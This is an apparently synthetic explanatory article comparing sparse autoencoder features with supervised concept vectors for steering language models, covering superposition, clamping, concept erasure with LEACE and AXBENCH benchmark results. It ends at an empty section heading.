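# Sparse autoencoder features and supervised concept vectors as targets for intervening on language models

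## What are dictionary features and supervised concept vectors?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and converts the result back into text. Researchers can edit the numbers while the model runs to move its output towards or away from a chosen concept. This is called steering, and its target is a direction in the space of internal numbers that corresponds to the concept.

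The directions used to intervene on a language model mostly come from one of two methods. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled text, and then search the dictionary for an entry that matches the concept they want. These entries are called dictionary features, or latents. Researchers can also collect examples with and without the concept and compute a direction by contrasting them. This direction is called a supervised concept vector.

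### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a vector. Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them, so each token has one running vector that continues from the first layer to the last. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from it and writing to it.

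An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. In most steering work, it comes from the residual stream. It has 1,024 entries in Pythia-410M, one of two small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Information flows only forwards through the text, so an activation reflects only the words up to and including its own token. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, the vector for "bar" is therefore the same in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal".

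### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction among its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it as a sum. Give each concept $i$ a fixed direction $W_i$, and let $x_i$ be the strength with which the concept is present. The activation is then

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

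The classic evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Elhage and colleagues add that a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in a single step, which it could not do if the concept were encoded nonlinearly. The hypothesis may be too simple. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a version in which some concepts take up several dimensions, so an edit along a single direction would change only part of such a concept.

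A space with $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, which seems far too few for everything a language model has learned. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and the number of those grows exponentially with $n$. These directions overlap slightly, so each active concept interferes with others by registering faintly as them. Sparsity limits this interference. Most concepts are absent from most text, so two that overlap seldom occur together.

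Elhage and colleagues built a small network to watch this happen. It had to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

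In the pentagon, an active concept also produces false readings for the other four. If all five directions have length 1 and one concept is active at strength 1, the readings are about 0.31 for its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, and about −0.81 for the two far corners. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset could cancel the 0.31 readings. Elhage and colleagues think it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, since each neuron helps represent many of them.

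### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition: given only the sums, find the directions that went into them. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and returns a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

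Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets small values to zero, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are weights and offsets that the SAE learns. Each latent has two vectors. The encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, detects the latent's pattern, and the decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, writes it into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder direction as the better representation of a concept. Weights that detect a signal well may not point in the same direction as the signal, because they also have to cancel whatever tends to occur with it.

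Training adjusts all of this to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. $S$ penalizes the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the squared distance. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild millions of activations from a few directions at a time is to find the directions the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which leaves open whether an SAE has recovered any particular structure.

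Designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$.

- The ReLU version zeroes negative values and charges for the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm), which has the unwanted effect of shrinking latents that ought to be on.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest values, zeroes the rest and so needs no penalty.
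- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes any value below it, leaves values above it untouched, and charges for the number of active latents (L0).

Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to small language models in 2023, and an Anthropic team applied them to a one-layer transformer the same year. By mid-2024, researchers had trained SAEs on commercial models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

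### How latents get their names

A newly trained SAE is a list of numbered directions. Jørgensen and Hansen compare it to a set of linear probes, or simple concept detectors, without known labels. People can't label millions of directions by hand, so researchers usually have another language model do it.

In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues used, the labelling model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on new passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the first five latents of one dictionary. GPT-4 described one as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, which scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored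 −0.11, which means the description was no help in predicting the latent's activity.

A description can also score well even though it is too broad. Gao and colleagues report a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every instance of "stop" scored highly. The scoring method gave credit for covering the passages where the feature was active, but too little for excluding the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis to be tested on unseen passages, including near misses.

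These descriptions also cover only what activates a latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use the logit lens to see which output tokens a latent promotes. This method multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word predictions, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. For one latent in Google's Gemma 2, the list begins with "hair", "Hair" and "hairs".

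### Computing a vector from labelled examples

To find a supervised concept vector, a researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer as $H^+$ and $H^-$, respectively. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, sets out the standard methods for computing a concept vector from them side by side.

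**Difference of means (DiffMean)** subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

The technique involves no training. Along with the concept, the vector captures anything else that differs on average between the two sets of texts, such as topic or length. Wu and colleagues trace the technique to 2016 work on image generators.

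**A probe** is a linear classifier. In the logistic-regression form, it learns a vector $w$ such that $s(h \cdot w)$ is close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones, where $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into that range. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or 0 and $N$ activations, training solves

$$\min_w \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, y_i \log s(h_i \cdot w) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1 - s(h_i \cdot w)\big) \Big]$$

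In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed using classifiers called probes to find out what a network's layers encode. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues named the direction that such a classifier learns a concept activation vector, and used it to measure how much a concept mattered to an image classifier's decisions. Like an SAE's encoder direction, a probe's weights detect a concept, and the direction that best detects a concept may work poorly for adding it to a model's activations.

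**A trained steering vector** skips detection. The researcher adds a vector $w$ to the activation at every token, checks how likely the model now finds the desired response $y$, and adjusts $w$ by gradient descent to make that response likelier:

$$\min_w \; -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{prompt};\ h \leftarrow h + w\big)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and the arrow marks the edit. Subramani and colleagues introduced the approach for language models in 2022. This method optimises the model's output directly, whereas DiffMean and the probe use only activations, so their effect on the output isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues train their own method, ReFT-r1, jointly for detection and output.

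### The Golden Gate Bridge by both routes

The best-known dictionary feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, latent 31164353 in the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The SAE learned it from ordinary text, without anyone specifying the bridge as a concept to find. Anthropic's May 2024 public note *Golden Gate Claude* describes it as "a specific combination of neurons" that activates at a mention or a picture of the bridge.

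Templeton and colleagues labelled the latent after training. They named it for the Golden Gate Bridge because essentially all the passages that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it identifies the text cleanly). Strong activations fitted the name very well, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The latent was also the most active one, on average, over the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in each of several languages. When the team fixed its activation at ten times the usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

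*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum critique, still objects to naming the latent after the bridge, arguing that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the latent is active. The two accounts are compatible, because a name taken from the passages that activate the latent most strongly describes its behaviour at high activations, where steering operates, but may describe its usual behaviour badly.

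Wu and colleagues illustrate the supervised method with the same concept, starting from the words "Golden Gate Bridge". For the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, answers ordinary instructions with 72 replies that mention the bridge. For the 72 negative examples, the model to be steered answers other instructions normally. Each text is labeled by its origin, so no one has to read and sort the texts. The label is coarse because every token inherits it, so even a comma in a reply about the bridge counts as a positive example. The method produces one vector for one concept at one layer.

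With an SAE, someone who wants the bridge feature still has to find it among the other dictionary entries. They can search the machine-written descriptions or use labelled examples. In one variant, Wu and colleagues used the same 144 texts to pick the latent whose activity best separated positives from negatives. Jørgensen and Hansen match latents to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Labels used this way help select an existing direction but don't affect where it points.

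The two methods also differ in where their costs arise. Wu and colleagues put their cost at about $0.008 per concept. That is roughly the price of the generated text, so the figure seems to leave out the computing time needed to run the model and fit the vector. At that rate, the 16,000 concepts in their largest collection would cost around $130.

Training SAEs can take a lot of compute and storage. For Gemma Scope 2, a suite of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Some of this training can be wasted. In the dictionary that contains the bridge latent, about 65% of the entries were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the original *Gemma Scope*, with SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, because the cost of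 training was keeping researchers outside industry from working with full sets of SAEs. Anyone who downloads such a dictionary only has to search it, and can look for concepts that no one had thought of when the training began.

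## How does each one change a model's activations?

To steer a model, a researcher replaces an activation $h$ at some layer with an edited vector $h'$, then runs the remaining layers. Below, $z_f$ is the activation of latent $f$ and $d_f$ is that latent's decoder direction.

### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest edit adds a fixed multiple of a direction $v$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

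The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$, and a negative value pushes the activations away from the concept. The direction $v$ can be a difference of means, a probe's weights, a trained vector or a latent's decoder direction. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) adds decoder directions this way, with $\alpha = 1$ at the last token of each passage. Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, including the special marker that opens the text.

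Duan also gives an approximate account of what happens further on. Let $\varphi_j(h)$ be the activation of some latent $j$ in a later layer. For a small push,

$$\varphi_j(h + \alpha v) - \varphi_j(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\varphi_j(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla\varphi_j(h)$ is the direction in which latent $j$ responds most strongly. An addition therefore moves every later latent whose gradient overlaps with $v$, whether or not the researcher intends it, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles each movement. The gradient also depends on $h$, so the same addition can have different effects on different inputs. This may partly explain why the same concept vector can work on one sample and fail on another, a problem described in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Lang Gao, 2026).

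Clamping looks more elaborate. In the SAE's list of latent activations $z$, the researcher overwrites $z_f$ with a chosen value $c$, and the decoder turns the altered list $z'$ into an activation. The decoder's output lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture, so Jørgensen and Hansen, following the procedure used on Claude 3 Sonnet, compute the reconstruction error $e$ beforehand and put it back at the end:

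$$e = h - (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the offsets and leaves $h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$. The lists $z'$ and $z$ differ only at position $f$, where the difference is $c - z_f$, and multiplying by $W_{\text{dec}}$ picks out the matching column, $d_f$. So

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

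This is ordinary vector addition with a strength that depends on the input. None of the other latents appear in the formula. The identity requires the error term, since an edit without it would also subtract $e$ from the activation.

Suppose a latent is clamped to $c = 10$. This adds $10\,d_f$ on a token where the latent is inactive and $6\,d_f$ where it is already at 4, but subtracts $5\,d_f$ where it is at 15. The same setting can therefore strengthen a concept in some contexts and weaken it in others, and Duan chose plain addition to avoid this. The latent's original value matters less as $c$ grows. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, the amount added could vary only between nine and ten times that maximum on ordinary text, so clamping was nearly the same as adding a constant.

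Clamping a latent to $c$ also doesn't guarantee that the encoder would output $c$ for that latent when run on the edited activation. If $w_f$ is the latent's encoder direction, the edit changes its pre-activation by $(c - z_f)(w_f \cdot d_f)$, which equals the intended change of $c - z_f$ only when $w_f \cdot d_f = 1$. The edit also shifts the pre-activations of other latents whose encoder directions have a nonzero dot product with $d_f$.

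### Zeroing, projecting out and copying

Three other common edits have the same form. In the table, $v$ has length 1, and a star marks values from a different input.

| Edit | New activation | What sets the size of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Adding $v$ | $h + \alpha v$ | The researcher's choice of $\alpha$ |
| Clamping latent $f$ to $c$ | $h + (c - z_f)\,d_f$ | $c$ and the latent's activation |
| Zeroing latent $f$ | $h - z_f\,d_f$ | The latent's activation |
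| Projecting out $v$ | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | The component of $h$ along $v$ |
| Copying latent $f$ from another input | $h + (z_f^* - z_f)\,d_f$ | The latent's activation on both inputs |

Zeroing a latent means clamping it with $c = 0$. This changes the activation only on tokens where the latent is active, and most latents are inactive on nearly every token. Projecting out a direction $v$ has no threshold, so it removes any component along $v$, positive or negative, on every token. In the toy model's pentagon, projecting out one concept would also remove the false reading of 0.31 that a neighbouring concept produces, which would distort the neighbour. A latent with a threshold above 0.31 would stay inactive at that reading, so zeroing it would change nothing.

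Copying values from another input is known as activation patching. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, stores the activations, and then inserts some of them while the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt. Replacing the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the prompts at that point. To test a narrower claim, the researcher copies only a chosen set $S$ of latents:

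$$h' = h + \sum_{f \in S} (z_f^* - z_f)\,d_f$$

If the model now answers "Rome", the copied latents carry enough information about the city to change the answer. The same test works for a unit-length concept vector, with $v \cdot h^*$ and $v \cdot h$ in place of the two latent activations. Each copied value comes from real text, so there is no need to guess a strength. However, the combination of copied and original values may never occur in ordinary text.

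An SAE latent and a supervised vector call for the same kind of edit. The edits differ in which direction they add, when they add it, and how strongly. The rule for setting the strength doesn't depend on where the direction came from. A researcher can add a decoder direction at constant strength, as Duan does, or use a probe to decide how much of a difference-of-means vector to add on each token.

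A direction built from labelled contrasts can be applied with a strength that varies by input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematical performance of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by rewriting some of its weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit amounts to steering. Because the small model tended to get stuck in loops, Astra built a direction from short synthetic pairs of texts with and without repetition. The new weights push activations along that direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Training a separate "sensing vector" to set the strength, while keeping the direction fixed, improved the results further.

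A transformer's own neurons work similarly. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

The directions themselves seem to differ a good deal. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, then decomposed each vector with an SAE. The matching latent was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which is no better than chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the test, because an SAE is trained to decompose whole activations, not the difference between two averages. Its encoder also outputs no negative values, so it can't record that a vector pushes against a latent. Still, a supervised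 vector for a concept evidently isn't just a noisy copy of the SAE's direction for it.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The standard account of why a direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one to add to a model's activations comes from brain imaging. Researchers there train classifiers on many sensors and can mistake the sensors with large weights for the source of the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with two sensors. One records the signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$, with half of its weight on a sensor that records none of the signal.

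A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data. Here the filter is $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$. They differ because the filter must also cancel the heartbeat.

The same thing happens with activations. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and the presence of a concept adds $\delta = (1, 0)$ to them. Everything else the model represents acts as noise, with covariance

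$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal 0.8 means that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. For Gaussian noise, the best linear reader points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

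The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, but it predicts much of the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first reduces that noise. Along $(1, 0)$, the concept shifts the reading by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Along $(1, -0.8)$, the shift is still 1, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. A well-trained probe will find a direction close to $(1, -0.8)$, while the difference of means averages the noise away and recovers $(1, 0)$.

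Adding the difference of means, $(1, 0)$, to an activation reproduces the change that the concept itself makes. Adding the reader, $(1, -0.8)$, makes the same change to the first coordinate but also lowers the second by 0.8, which alters whatever else the model stores there. This moves the two coordinates in opposite directions, when they normally move together. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, adding the reader moves the activation by 2.85, compared with 1.67 for the difference of means, so it takes the activation further from what the later layers usually receive.

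A probe is still useful for finding a writing direction, because Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter $w$ can be converted into its pattern. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data. In the example, multiplying $\Sigma$ by $(1, -0.8)$ gives $(0.36, 0)$, which again points along $(1, 0)$. The filter and pattern point the same way only if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues say this hardly ever holds in real brain recordings, and there is little reason to expect it of a language model's activations.

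An SAE uses separate vectors to detect a concept and to change the activations. In the example, a latent for the concept could have an encoder direction near $(1, -0.8)$ and a decoder direction near $(1, 0)$. Clamping would use the encoder to set the size of the change and the decoder to set its direction. The decoder also gets its direction in much the way Haufe and colleagues recommend. They show that the pattern is the vector that best reconstructs the data from the extracted signal, in squared error, and an SAE's decoder is also trained to minimise squared error. A probe has no decoder, so steering by adding its weights changes the activations along a direction that was learned for detection. This may help to explain why probes detect concepts well but steer poorly in the AXBENCH benchmark.

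This argument identifies the direction that most resembles a natural occurrence of the concept, but the model may respond more strongly to a different direction. Suppose a later layer measures the concept by taking the dot product of the activation with $(1, -0.8)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ raises that measurement by 1, while adding $(1, -0.8)$ raises it by 1.64, or by 1.28 if the added vector is scaled to length 1. A steering vector trained only on the model's output may therefore drift towards $(1, -0.8)$, which may change the output more than the natural direction does but is also more disruptive.

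### Erasing a concept with the least change

The difference between reading and writing matters even more when removing a concept. In the example, after training a probe and projecting out its weights, the average activations with and without the concept still differ by about $(0.39, 0.49)$, so a new probe would still detect the concept.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for preventing this. A concept is linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. This holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Equal averages are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average activation. If the classes share one average, the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

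For a concept that is either present or absent, an edit therefore has to cancel the difference of means $\delta$. Projecting out $\delta$ does that, but it usually isn't the smallest edit that works. The smallest, in mean squared distance, is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ whitens the data, meaning that it rescales activations until every direction has equal variance and none are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part along the whitened concept direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For a present-or-absent concept, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ with an inverse, the formula reduces to

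$$r(h) = h - \frac{(\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta)\cdot(h - \mu)}{(\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta)\cdot\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE reads along $\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$, the direction of the best reader, and writes along $\delta$, the difference of means. In the example, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ measured from their averages, it turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0.8\,x_2,\ x_2)$. It keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts, because that part is shared noise rather than the concept. Projecting out $(1, 0)$ removes that part too, giving $(0, x_2)$. If the concept is present half the time, the mean squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are identical when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, because the reading and writing directions then coincide.

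LEACE can delete far fewer dimensions than an older method, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a classifier, projects out its weights and repeats. In the LEACE paper's test of removing part-of-speech information from BERT, a small language model, 20 rounds of the older method deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still do better than guessing the most common label. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. In another test, LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender only at chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

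The team also used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of several larger models, fitting each layer's edit on activations already changed by the earlier edits. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A similar erasure method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, so anyone relying on that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on grammar. LEACE may cause some overestimation too. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequency, which is hard to explain by the loss of grammatical categories alone.

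The guarantee covers only linear predictors and their average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept, and that even a linear score may rank examples better than chance. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a concept that LEACE has erased from an earlier layer. The LEACE team conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activation, unless it draws on detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

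### One vector for four behaviours

All of these edits assume that a direction has a stable meaning, so a larger push should give more of the same concept, and two pushes together should give both. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (John Hewitt, November 2026) presents two constructions that violate this assumption.

Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ together with four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, so that adding each $\alpha_i v$ steers the model towards a different one of four tasks and not the other three. One task was to respond with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model, to prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a vector that made the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for shifting the model's output distribution. Hewitt also trained two vectors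 that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

Neither result could occur if Duan's small-push approximation held at the strengths Hewitt used. Under that approximation, a change in $\alpha$ rescales every downstream effect by the same factor, so the pattern of effects stays the same. Larger pushes leave this regime, and a few ordinary neurons are enough to make a response depend on strength. For instance, the combination

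$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \text{ReLU}(\alpha - 3)$$

is zero up to $\alpha = 1$, rises to 1 at $\alpha = 2$, and is zero again from $\alpha = 3$ onwards. A network with many such combinations could respond to separate bands of strength along one line in quite different ways.

The constructions show that successful steering at one strength doesn't establish what a direction means, but they don't show that directions from SAEs or differences of means behave like the constructed vectors. Hewitt optimised those vectors to have the odd property, and a space with thousands of dimensions gives an optimiser many directions to choose from. The hypothesis is also about how a model encodes concepts in its own activations, and a vector trained to produce certain outputs needn't resemble anything the model computes on ordinary text.

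Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it. He sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences of means more natural than trained vectors, which steer better in several comparisons, and he asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair demand, but the example with correlated noise suggests the start of an answer. The difference of means there is exactly what the concept adds to an activation, and optimising a vector only for its effect on outputs does not favour that direction. Hewitt also grants that some directions may be truly linear, and that additive steering and linear probes work well, but he objects to relying on linearity without testing it.

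Both SAE latents and concept vectors need testing at the strengths at which they will be used. Testing is especially important when a latent is clamped far above its natural range, because the passages used to name the latent contain no activations that high. Increasing the strength of an SAE latent or a difference-of-means vector step by step, and checking for unrelated behaviours at each step, would show whether Hewitt's result extends to the directions people use in practice.

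## Which gives stronger control over a concept that can be named?

Someone who can name a concept can get it into a model's replies by finding the sparse autoencoder feature whose description matches it, computing a vector from examples, fine-tuning the model, or asking for the concept in the prompt. Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH in January 2025 to compare all four methods on the same test.

The researchers edited activations at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. Each of these four settings had its own list of 500 concepts. For the SAE method, they added the decoder direction of the latent whose description had supplied the concept. They derived the supervised vectors from the 144 labelled texts for each concept. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction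 to include the concept, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

### How AXBENCH scores a reply

For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary user requests. The researchers try a range of steering strengths, use five of the requests to choose the best one, and score the replies to the other five. GPT-4o-mini then grades each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how far the concept is present ($c$), how well the reply follows the instruction ($i$), and how fluent it is ($f$). The reply's total is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

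$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

and is zero if any grade is zero.

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the target concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent reply that talks only about the bridge gets 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The ordinary average of these scores is 1.33, but the harmonic mean, which is used as the overall score, is 0. A clumsy reply that explains the egg poorly and mentions the bridge awkwardly gets 1 on all three, so its overall score is 1. Claude 3 Sonnet could easily have scored 0 on requests like this one while it was identifying itself as the bridge.

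The scoring rule makes it hard to find a good strength. Steering too weakly leaves the concept out, while steering too strongly ruins fluency or stops the model from following the request. A direction scores well only if some strength avoids both failures.

It also means that the averages mostly reflect how often a method avoids a zero. With whole-number grades, the only totals above zero are 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, so if a share $p$ of replies avoids a zero, the average must lie between $p$ and $2p$. For example, an average of 0.165 implies that between 8% and 17% of replies scored above zero.

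### The results

AXBENCH also measures detection, or how well each method identifies texts that contain the concept. It uses AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four settings.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
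| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels (SAE-A) | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained only on the output | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Bag of words | – | 0.914 |

LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, while LoReFT keeps the weights unchanged and learns an edit to the activations whose size and direction depend on the input. The bag-of-words method counts the words in a text and does not use the model's activations.

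Prompting did best by a wide margin. By the reasoning above, between 45% and 89% of its replies scored above zero, compared with 27% to 54% for ReFT-r1, 12% to 24% for DiffMean and 5% to 10% for the probe. Even ReFT-r1, the best single vector in the table, therefore scored zero on at least 46% of replies. The SAE and DiffMean both scored zero on more than three quarters, so comparing them means comparing two weak methods.

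In all four settings, prompting scored highest, followed by ReFT-r1, DiffMean, the SAE and the probe, but the gaps varied. DiffMean led the SAE by 0.12 and 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model, but by only 0.03 at the later layer of the smaller model and 0.02 at that of the larger. Most of DiffMean's average advantage therefore depends on where the researcher intervenes. Model size mattered more for prompting, which rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B because larger models follow prompts better. ReFT-r1 had no similar gain and fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.52.

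### Good detectors that steer badly

The supervised methods in AXBENCH differed widely in how well they steered. Given the same 144 texts, ReFT-r1 steered more than five times as well as the probe, with the SAE between them. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than an SAE latent that nobody had fitted to the concept, so the results don't support a general claim that supervision beats dictionaries.

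DiffMean and the probe illustrate this especially well, because their detection scores differ by only 0.002 but DiffMean's steering score is more than twice the probe's. The earlier example with correlated noise may explain the difference in steering.

Among SAE latents, too, better detection did not improve steering. The SAE scored 0.695 on detection when latents were chosen by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues chose them with the training labels instead, the score rose to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a latent that tracked the concept, so most of the weakness in detection came from the descriptions, which often pointed to a different latent. Yet the latents chosen with labels scored 0.157 on steering, against 0.165 for those chosen by description, a difference too small to mean much.

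This leaves open whether some other latent would have steered well. Choosing a latent by how well it detects the concept will miss any latent that strongly affects the output but responds only loosely to the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue in a partial rebuttal that AXBENCH did not give SAEs a fully fair test, and much of the later dispute concerns how to choose the latent.

### How ReFT-r1 learns one vector for both jobs

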